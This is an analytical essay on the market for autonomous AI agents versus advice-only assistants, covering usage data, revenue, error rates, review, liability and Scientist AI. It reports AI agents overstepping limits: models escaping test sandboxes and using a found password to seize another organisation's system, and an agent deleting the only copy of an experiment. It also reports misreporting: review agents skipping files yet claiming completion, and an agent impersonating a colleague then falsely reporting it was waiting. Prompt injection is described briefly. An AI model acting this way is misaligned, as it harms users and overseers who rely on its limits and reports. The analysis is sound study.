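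People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic thinks that as people gain experience, they stop checking each action in advance and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong.

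Harder work may explain some of the interruptions, because Anthropic also found that people interrupt more on complex tasks, which experienced users may attempt more often. The comparison also leaves out anyone who disliked Claude Code and stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions. Still, the results give little support to the idea that people lose interest in what an agent is doing once they trust it.

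Long unattended runs were rare. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and that hardly changed over several months. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls made through its API, which lets other companies build Claude into their own software. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the calls, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones.

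These percentages are uncertain because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic could see each call only in isolation. Customers might review the finished work where Anthropic cannot see it, which would make the 73 per cent figure too low. The sample also counts calls, not customers, so a long programming job with hundreds of calls counts for far more than a short task.

A person can also be involved without watching closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests for permission to carry out an action. Most of those actions were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But they rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented. They apparently cared much more about choosing the direction of the work than about approving each command. A seller who restricts an agent by requiring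 approval at every step would therefore delay and annoy customers to give them a kind of control that many of them hardly use.

Many users had already found ways to avoid approving each action. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and small-team plans. In this mode, an automated check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. In October Anthropic said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves, but any later rise in unsupervised work will partly reflect the new default, so it will be weaker evidence of what customers want.

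### Handing over tasks or working together

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into two groups. In "automation", a person gives Claude a task and little further input. In "augmentation", the person learns from Claude, asks it for feedback or works with it over several rounds.

On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, the lead has shifted between augmentation and automation. Augmentation led by 56 per cent to 41 in January 2025, but automation was slightly ahead by August. Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation led again in November 2025, by 52 per cent to 45. It thought new features such as memory and file creation might have encouraged people to stay involved, but judged that the longer trend was still towards automation. For February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported another slight rise in augmentation.

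Businesses that connect to Claude through the API delegate more than Claude.ai users do. In September 2025 Anthropic classified 77 per cent of these businesses' uses as automation, compared with about half on Claude.ai. The February 2026 report found a sharp fall in automation in the API data, which could mean that businesses were reconsidering how much to delegate.

A change in the mix of users is at least as likely an explanation. Programming was moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, which by then supplied a large share of the API traffic Anthropic sampled. Claude Code splits each job into smaller calls, and the classifier labels these as separate tasks. An influx of programmers working back and forth with an agent would lower the automated share even if no business had stopped automating any tasks. Meanwhile, two automated uses, sales outreach and trading and market monitoring, each at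 least doubled their share of API traffic between November and February.

Anthropic's distinction between automation and augmentation also doesn't match the one between advice and action. Anthropic counts "translate this document" as automation, although a chatbot can do it without acting outside the conversation. It counts a programmer correcting an agent as it edits her files as augmentation. An advice-only assistant could therefore serve many customers whose use Anthropic calls automated, and an agent could serve many who want to collaborate.

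How much people delegate seems to depend heavily on the product they use. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Claude's chat product and Cowork, its agent for office work, combined. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they wanted the same kind of result. For example, producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, but a median of one human prompt in Claude Code.

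Claude Code was still 0.26 points higher even among conversations that used the same model, Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet. People who intend to delegate may choose Claude Code, so the product may not cause the whole gap. But if its design matters as much as Anthropic suspects, a seller could keep customers involved by building a product around conversation, and could lose that effect by adding an agent to it. Anthropic began adding an agent to its own chat product in September 2026, when it started merging Cowork with Claude.ai so that users can go from a simple question to a long task in one conversation (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

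### Where Anthropic's money comes from

The best public evidence on spending is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Usage-based sales, where customers pay for how much they use the models, made up 80 per cent of revenue.

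The share of revenue from agents could be higher or lower than 80 per cent, because a shop that uses Claude to answer customers' questions also pays by usage, while many programmers use Claude Code on a fixed subscription. The figure does show that long tasks suit the seller. When customers pay by usage, an hour-long task brings in much more revenue than a quick answer because it uses many more tokens.

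An earlier estimate covers only Claude Code. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts its revenue in February 2026 at an annual rate of over $2.5 billion, about 18 per cent of Anthropic's $14 billion total. Agents as a whole probably accounted for more, because this figure leaves out Cowork and all the agents that other companies build on Claude.

The prospectus also reports that users of Claude Enterprise, the plan for large organisations, who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026. The heaviest 5 per cent of Claude Code users cost about 20 times as much, or up to roughly $1,500. The summary of 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese article on the prospectus, wrongly applies the 20-times figure to Claude Code users in general.

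The correct figure still sets a lower limit on the average. If 5 per cent of Claude Code users spend 20 times as much as the average non-coder, then the average Claude Code user spends at least as much as the average non-coder, even if the other 95 per cent spend nothing (0.05 × 20 = 1). The true ratio between the two averages lies somewhere between 1 and 20. This ratio compares programming with other work more than it compares agents with advice, because people who don't use Claude Code may still use Cowork.

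Spending by customer is even more uneven. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports from the updated prospectus that a little over 11,900 customers each generated at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September 2026, for a combined $26.1 billion, or 74 per cent of the total. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26 per cent. The average large customer therefore spent about $2.2 million in the year, and the average small one about $230, or $19 a month.

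Nobody has published a breakdown of what the large customers buy. Two facts from Anthropic's usage reports suggest that agents and automated work make up much of what they buy. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls through the API in early 2026, and Claude Code users used it for an average of 20 hours a week. Employers tend to be willing to pay for a product that their staff use for half the working week.

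Anthropic may not be typical. It has concentrated on businesses and programmers, whereas OpenAI has a much larger consumer audience and has published token counts without the corresponding revenue. Figures from outside the two companies are rare, but Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, can see what its clients pay for. According to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Ramp's data showed Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026. This fits the view that businesses favour a company known for agents, but they may have preferred its models for other reasons, and Ramp's clients may differ from other firms.

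Axios also describes companies pushing back against the cost of AI. That could help a cheap assistant, since agents are the expensive part. But spending kept rising despite the pushback. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, more than in the whole first half, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its growth slowed, though, and it returned to an operating loss.

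### Who still wants advice

The strongest evidence of lasting demand for advice comes from individuals. Fewer than one in a hundred individuals active on ChatGPT or Codex used Codex, though this is a slightly unfair test because OpenAI first built it for programmers. Personal conversations with Claude's chat product and Cowork are more revealing. Their most common results were explanations, at 25 per cent, and recommendations, at 22 per cent, while only 6 per cent produced a document. Someone who wants to know why her knee hurts or which film to watch has nothing to delegate once she has the answer.

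Personal use grows as AI reaches more people. Between November 2025 and February 2026, it rose from 35 to 42 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai, partly because more casual users were signing up, while the share for schoolwork fell. Early adopters, many of them programmers, are therefore a poor guide to what later customers will want.

Some people are willing to delegate shopping and travel, which seem obvious uses for a consumer agent because they end in a purchase. Johnston and colleagues cite an earlier study of an agent that Perplexity built into a web browser, whose first users tried it for both, as well as for work and learning. But online commerce accounted for no more than a few per cent of tool calls on Anthropic's API in early 2026. Consumers also have less to gain from agents than firms do. An agent that saves someone twenty minutes on a hotel booking twice a year is hard to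 sell at $20 a month, even if it works perfectly.

Workers want some help from assistants and some from autonomous agents. In April 2026 Anthropic began a survey of Claude users and linked about 9,700 responses to the respondents' usage. When asked what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years, over half described working with AI on things that felt meaningful or keeping a career that mattered, and just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. The two groups must overlap, and a person can consistently want an agent for expense claims and an adviser for a difficult negotiation.

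People who delegated the most were also the most optimistic about what AI would do for their pay, job security and chances of finding work. Using agents may have reassured them, or optimists may be more willing to delegate. There is no sign in the survey that heavy users regret delegating and want to go back to plain advice.

The respondents were far from typical workers, however. About 30 per cent had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of workers in the United States, and Anthropic excluded people who rarely used Claude. Only 12 per cent were women, and the share of women's sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's, even after Anthropic accounted for occupation. A representative sample might therefore show more interest in collaboration. But it would still only measure what workers hope for, and in most workplaces the employer chooses and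 pays for the software.

### What a restricted product could win

An advice-only assistant could probably keep most individual users, and many people in firms who mainly need answers, explanations and drafts. In the most extreme case, it might win all 40 million of Anthropic's smaller customers and none of the 11,900 large ones, which would give it 99.97 per cent of the customers and 26 per cent of the revenue. In reality, some small customers are programmers who pay for Claude Code, and large ones also buy plain answers. Even so, a company could have by far the most users while most of the money went to sellers of agents.

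A supervised agent has much better prospects with the businesses that spend the most. Programmers already use such agents heavily, and they often interrupt the agents or reject their plans, which suggests that they want to keep some control. But if the product demands approval for every command, customers will turn the requests off or switch to another product. If it asks only about plans and risky actions, it may suit them well, but it will be closer to an autonomous agent than the word "supervised" suggests.

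Limits on agents' aims fit present demand even better. The groups of tool calls that Anthropic rated as most autonomous included calls by agents that sent meeting reminders, checked whether computer systems were working, and watched an inbox for urgent messages. Nobody approved each step, but the jobs were as narrow as the auction bot's. Other agents did riskier work, such as trading cryptocurrency for profit, although Anthropic could not tell whether those trades were real. A narrowly motivated agent could do nearly all of this work.

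These sales figures don't establish whether buyers would also pay for an agent with open-ended goals, because customers have had few chances to buy one that works reliably. Anthropic evidently expects them to pay for one. Franzen reports that the company told investors it wants to give Claude increasingly open-ended assignments, some lasting weeks.

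## Errors, review and liability as costs of autonomy

An agent working unsupervised on an assignment for weeks has thousands of chances to make a mistake. This gives customers a reason to buy advice from an assistant instead, or to buy an agent that stops to check with them. But customers who stay with assistants only because agents make mistakes will switch to agents once they stop making them.

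### How errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time, mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing N steps is then 0.99^N, or about 37 per cent for 100 steps. An equally accurate adviser does less damage, because a person considers each answer before acting on it.

An agent that succeeds at each step 99.9 per cent of the time has about a 90 per cent chance of completing a 100-step task, but only about a 37 per cent chance of completing a 1,000-step task. To handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, it must make a tenth as many mistakes per step.

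The result is very different if something catches mistakes before they do harm. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided a task into single steps and had a language model answer each one repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, the vote produces the right answer with probability

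p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of two votes, the chance of getting a step right is about 99.99 per cent. The chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 per cent to 99, while the computing cost only slightly more than doubles. The researchers' system made over a million moves without an error to solve a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The puzzle suits voting unusually well because each step is tiny and has one right answer. An agent that has misunderstood what its client wants, by contrast, will probably make the same mistake on the second vote.

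An agent can also repair its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers. At each step, an error-free run has a 3 per cent chance of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5 per cent chance of failing for good. About 10 per cent of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never repairs errors, and about 60 per cent survive if it has a 25 per cent chance of repairing an error at each step.

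Real agents have been poor at correcting their mistakes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science, using models older than those now on sale. After their first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5 per cent of runs, and in 38.5 per cent they never noticed the mistake. One wrong step made the next 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) similarly found that average accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of long runs to 44 per cent in the last third. When errors cluster like this, more runs have none, so the simple formula can underestimate success as well as overestimate it.

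The agent often has the information it needs to spot the mistake. Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs from systems in which several agents work together. In 72 per cent, the record contained evidence that contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. They also describe an agent working in a simulated software company. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

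A person glancing at that log would have seen the problem, and better software might too. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find the first wrong step in a run, then used it to pick the best of several attempts at each task. On a test of command-line tasks, the success rate rose from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent, which removed nearly half of the failures. On a programming test, it rose only from 75.6 to 78.0 per cent. The method also requires attempts that the user can throw away, so it works for code but not for emails already sent to a client.

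The unreliability of agents is therefore a weak basis for selling a restricted product. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on how agents fail, cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the length of tasks the best models can complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR attributes this mainly to better reliability and recovery from errors. If the extra risk of error that the accountant accepts by delegating halved every seven months, it would fall from four percentage points to a quarter of a point in 28 months. Delegation would then pay unless an error cost her more than $32,000, up from $2,000.

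Rare, irreversible mistakes will probably remain a problem for longer. In one run that Rahman and colleagues studied, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The test counted the run as a success, so a rising success rate may hide damage that would matter a great deal to a customer.

A bank can prevent some of this damage with ordinary engineering, without waiting for a better model. In one test that Wang and colleagues cite, leading models repeated a request for a change, such as a payment, in 56 to 74 per cent of episodes. Attaching a unique key to each request, so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat, cut duplicates from 28 per cent to 4 per cent.

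### When people cannot keep up with review

A buyer can have people check the agent's work, but a faster agent doesn't make them read any faster. According to Franzen, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that human reviewers may not keep pace with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents this at a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

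People still reviewed more code than before. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310, and the number people commented on rose from about 39 to about 65. But the number with no human comment rose from about 61 to 245.

The company responded to the shortage of reviewers by giving AI more of the reviewing rather than going back to AI that only advises. Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly, and developers did not become more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These measures miss faults that nobody has found yet, and the company was unusually keen on AI, so He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

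Other firms have the same bottleneck. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, a software vendor, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests, but review took 91 per cent longer. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between those who think human review is holding back the gains from AI and those who think people must stay accountable at every step. StrongDM, a software company, has instructed its agents that humans must not review code.

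Slow review makes an agent less useful, but it rarely makes advice the better purchase. A person who buys only advice has to do the rest of the task herself, which usually takes longer than checking an agent's result. Slow review therefore puts supervised agents at a disadvantage mainly against agents that nobody checks. As automated reviewers improve, more buyers will be tempted to drop human review.

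The automated reviewers are not yet good enough to make that safe everywhere. In a study that Wang and colleagues cite, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68 per cent of runs. In 80 per cent of those runs, they claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the skipped files. Buyers have good reason to keep paying people to check work where a missed fault could kill someone or ruin a client.

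### Who pays for the damage

A company's AI purchasing agent might order 10,000 chairs instead of 100. If an employee had made that mistake, established rules would help a court decide whether the company had to honour the order. Anthropic's prospectus warns that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions legally bind the organisation that deployed it. This doubt hardly arises with an advice-only assistant, because a person places the order.

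The seller may be liable too. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus, lists possible claims for defective products, negligence and failure to warn, and acknowledges that courts haven't settled whether AI is a product or a service. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) describes similar warnings in an earlier, confidential version. In that version, Anthropic said that the limits on liability in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate" (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*).

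Companies have strong reasons to list every risk they can think of before selling shares, because investors may sue over one they left out. The warnings are good evidence that the legal questions are open, but poor evidence of how often customers will lose money. The head of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct an agent, but has also asked whether an innocent user should be liable for something unforeseeable.

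Courts will reduce this uncertainty as they decide cases. Agents will cost more if courts hold sellers responsible, and errors will cost buyers more if courts hold them responsible instead. Either way, the expected cost of liability will fall as agents cause less harm, so it will also protect assistants less as models improve.

Companies can also be liable when an AI only gives advice. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares.

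Insurance could turn an unpredictable loss into a regular payment, but some insurers want to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, WR Berkley and other insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. The exclusions covered chatbots as well as agents, so an advice-only product gains from exclusions only if insurers treat it more favourably than an agent.

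They might have reason to. If 10,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of a claim each year, and the claims are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will seldom be off by more than 20. If all the firms run the same model and a single fault affects them all, the insurer may face no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 claims in the other. A popular adviser can give the same bad advice to millions of people, but they act on it at different times, and some will notice the mistake. Simultaneous claims could remain a problem even with very reliable models, because many customers would still depend on the same few models.

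The largest losses may be uninsurable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning in the prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. Neither the developer nor its customers have a financial reason to count the other $900 million, so the danger that matters most to the market-dominance route barely affects the price of agents.

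### Access is a security risk

An agent may do anything for somebody who tricks it that it can do for its owner. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the AI will read. An advice-only assistant that obeys them may give its user a bad answer, which she might notice, but an agent with access to her email and bank account may send away her files or money.

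In one early test that Wang and colleagues cite, such attacks succeeded in 24 per cent of 1,054 cases against an agent running GPT-4, a model from 2023. In another, hostile content in shared documents reached 60 to 80 per cent of the agents in a group as they passed work to one another. Newer models may resist these attacks better, but attackers can use newer models too. Customers also give agents more access as the agents become more useful, so the possible loss may grow even as attacks become less likely to succeed.

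An agent can misuse its access even when no attacker is involved. Almazora reports that four of Anthropic's models got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems because an error had left the environments connected to the internet. One kept working on a task it couldn't complete, found a stored password and used it to take control of another organisation's system. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

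Security gives limited products an advantage that may persist as models improve. If an auction bot can spend at most $500, an attacker who takes complete control of it can steal no more than $500 from that account. Limiting a system's aims offers less protection, because the attack is meant to give it a different aim. But any product with narrow permissions has this advantage, and many useful agents can do their jobs with such permissions.

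### What law and public purchasing could add

Law can make autonomy expensive even when customers don't mind it. In *How to not build AGI*, another chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposes making developers and operators strictly liable for systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and capable. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Aguirre also wants the liability to be joint and several, so that the victim can collect the full amount from any of the responsible parties. In some cases he would add personal criminal liability.

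A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability through a "safe harbour" by making a convincing case that its system was weak, narrow or passive, used little computing power, or came with sufficient guarantees of safety and control. Aguirre uses "passive" to mean largely incapable of independent action, which describes an advice-only assistant. "Narrow" refers to the range of tasks a system can do, so a broadly capable agent with narrow aims would not qualify automatically. Its seller would have to show that those aims kept it under control.

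Suppose an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $1 million of harm to outsiders, who can prove negligence a quarter of the time. The expected cost is $250 a year under fault-based liability and $1,000 under strict liability. Strict liability therefore adds $750 a year to the cost of the agent, which helps its passive rival. If the agent becomes ten times safer, strict liability adds only $75. But requiring a person to approve certain decisions adds the same cost however good the agent is, because the person's time must still be paid for.

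Aguirre does not expect liability to be enough, and argues that preventing large-scale harm will require licensing and limits on computing power. He suggests liability because governments could clarify it quickly, while regulation takes time. The example of the $10 trillion loss supports him, since a lawsuit is a weak threat when no defendant could pay.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and organisations that use them must assign competent people to do so. The Act mostly classes systems as high-risk by their use, such as hiring or lending, rather than by how independently they act. An assistant that only ranks job applicants can therefore require oversight, while an agent that books holidays does not. The Act exempts some systems that carry out a narrow procedural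 task or prepare material for a human decision, which could help narrow products.

Even for high-risk uses, the Act permits supervised agents. It would restrain autonomous agents only if the oversight were real, and a reviewer who approves everything without comment may formally satisfy the duty. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Sellers of agents can use the extra time to win customers who may then oppose the duties.

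Governments can also influence how AI is designed through what they buy. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to ensure human oversight of "high-impact" AI, which it defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Like the European rule, this definition covers some AI that only gives advice. The requirement therefore gives suppliers a reason to build in human approval, but no reason to limit their products to advice.

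Public buyers can also punish restraint, so a seller that depends on public contracts may lose money by keeping its product restricted. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the government use its models for everything the law permits, including fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. The Department of War then designated it a supply-chain risk. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

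### Useful agents, foreign firms and in-house work

Rules aimed at autonomous agents may also affect supervised ones. A coding agent that works for hours between reviews is capable, fairly general and somewhat autonomous, and no obvious line separates it from the systems Aguirre wants to discourage. Its seller could apply for a safe harbour, but a large company could prepare the case more easily than a small one. If the rule drove supervised agents off the market along with autonomous ones, buyers would lose most of the labour savings from delegating and would have good reason to lobby for repeal.

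Companies might also move the work to another jurisdiction. Aguirre accepts that a developer can generally get around a local ban this way, so he wants international agreements for the most dangerous systems. Rules on use are harder to escape than rules on development. A foreign company that sells a hiring system to European employers still has to comply with the EU's AI Act, but one that develops agents outside the EU for customers outside the EU does not.

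Rules are even harder to apply to work that stays inside a company. According to Nolan, Anthropic states in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research. Procurement rules don't cover agents that a developer uses for its own projects. Aguirre's liability rule would cover them, since it applies to creating and operating a system as well as selling it, but a lawsuit requires a victim who knows what happened. So a developer could lose every customer for its agents to a legally favoured assistant and still run the agents itself.

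The effects of law can also be confused with those of the market. A hospital that buys an assistant because agents make too many mistakes is making a market choice, but if it would prefer an agent and buys the assistant to comply with an oversight duty or avoid strict liability, the purchase is a result of law. Ordinary contract and negligence law apply to nearly everything people sell, so they are part of any market. A rule that singles out autonomy is a policy, which a legislature can postpone or repeal.

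Anthropic sells a version of Claude for financial advisers, and Almazora reports that investment recommendations, messages to clients and other regulated work remain subject to human approval. Advisers may like having the final say, or they may want it because they answer to a regulator, and their purchases for regulated work don't show which. The amount of approval the same firms ask for when an agent does their unregulated office work would be more informative.

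## Whether narrow motives cost performance or help sales

A seller can also limit an agent's aims without changing its permissions. Buyers can't inspect a model's aims, so they will judge such a product by how capable it is and how well it obeys. A model with narrow aims could either have no goals for anything that happens after it answers, or act freely but aim only to do what its user has told it to do.

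### Training a model to explain

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is the main advocate of a model with no stake in the outcome. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. They argue that ordinary training gives models unwanted goals, because learning to predict human text teaches a model to imitate people, including their drive to survive, and rewarding answers that people like teaches it to please them. Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build Scientist AI. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compared it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

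In July 2026 LawZero published a detailed design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which starts by relabelling the training text. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this person wrote, on this date, that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the claim is false. Only things like measurements, proofs and program outputs go in as facts.

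The developers then train a predictor to explain these records. To explain why someone wrote that the Earth is flat, the predictor must assign probabilities to several hypotheses, including that the Earth really is flat. The better explanation is that the writer shares a group's false belief, because that also fits everything else in the data about planets. Since the model has learned separate forms for claims and facts, a user can ask whether something is true instead of what a person would say about it. For hard questions, a component called the Explainer generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is.

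The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the model's starting assumptions and all its evidence. Developers score the predictor only on how closely its answers match this ideal for a fixed set of data. Suppose that forecasting a bank's failure would start a run and cause the bank to fail. The predictor may take that effect into account, but the developers never reward it for causing the failure. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence-invariance.

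Finally, ordinary software around the predictor releases or withholds each answer. It asks the predictor for the probability of some specified harm if the answer goes out (p₁) and if it doesn't (p₀), and withholds the answer when

ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)) ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. If an answer would raise the risk from 1 to 2 per cent, the left side is about 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it. A rise from one in a million to two in a million also comes to about 0.7, unless the designers ignore probabilities that small. Such caution makes sense for a pandemic, but a customer with an ordinary question would experience it as a pointless refusal. The choice of harms and threshold would therefore affect sales.

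### What the safety argument assumes

Training might still happen to produce a predictor whose errors add up to something harmful. To get past the safety check, it would have to underestimate danger consistently across many questions, or by a very large amount. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

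If a disaster required 30 wrong safety judgements, and a random predictor had an independent 50 per cent chance of making each one, R would be about one in a billion. Even if training multiplied R by a million, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be less than one in a thousand.

This example depends on the 30 errors being independent, but a single false belief, such as that a certain chemical is harmless, could produce them all at once. Bengio and colleagues argue that C and R should both be small, but they have not measured either. They also assume that nobody has slanted the predictor's starting assumptions or data, and that no training signal depends on the consequences of its answers, which they admit is hard to verify from its behaviour.

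The paper specifies what the relabelling software must do but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, hidden instructions from attackers, uncoordinated honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on the predictor. Developers have good reasons to try the design, but customers can't yet rely on the paper as assurance that any particular product has narrow aims.

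### The cost of catching up

In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that Scientist AI could use the same raw data as today's models and most of the same tools. Developers would change the training objective and how they present the data. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarized him as arguing that the design need not cost more and might even be more capable. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise claims that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety".

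Even if that is right, customers pay for more than accuracy. A perfect predictor that leaves the accountant to reconcile the books herself saves her little of the time that an agent would. Bengio accepts that people want agents, and he now wants to turn the predictor into one. The system would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action that scores well. He believes that the predictor's mathematics can provide similar guarantees for the agent.

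A system that searches for high-scoring actions will also find the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor wrongly approves one dangerous action in 1,000 and the search covers 10,000 dangerous actions, about ten will get through, and one of those may appear to serve the user's goal best. Bengio proposes that the predictor also estimate how reliable its answers are, so that the system can reject actions it is unsure about. This works only if those estimates are accurate in the unusual cases that the search finds. LawZero was still researching the agent when it published the July paper.

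*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical essay, argues, much as Gwern did, that a system learns less if it can't seek out information. For example, people who take a vitamin may be healthier because the vitamin works or because healthy people buy vitamins, and more data of the same kind may never settle which. An AI could find out by running a trial, but it could also learn from trials that people have run and propose new ones. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add the results to the data for a later round of training. The restriction therefore slows learning more than it limits what the AI can learn. The slowdown could be large in programming, where an agent can test an idea in seconds.

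Wiblin also reports the objection that the leading models are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the spring of 2026 and would need billions to train a model on the scale of the leading ones. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $35 million every four and a half hours. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July and could grow to 100 within a year.

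Wiblin pointed out that if the design were as good as Bengio believes, large companies would probably be investing in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. Wiblin suggested that a company behind its competitors might risk trying the design. Bengio found this plausible, but neither named such a company.

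LawZero's first product will probably be a guardrail that checks the actions other companies' agents propose and blocks harmful ones. This could make agents safer, but it would also make them easier to sell, which works against starving them of revenue. LawZero doesn't seem to mind, since its co-president, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that his team would celebrate if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought its product. The market is also fairly small. One forecast that Patriquin cites puts worldwide sales of AI trust, risk and security products at $21 billion in 2035, not much more than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

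### Agents that aim only to follow instructions

An instruction-following agent may use dozens of tools and run for weeks, but it aims only to do what its user has asked, and it stops or changes course when she tells it to. Developers already train agents to follow instructions, so this narrow motive requires no new design. It also keeps all the labour savings that make agents attractive.

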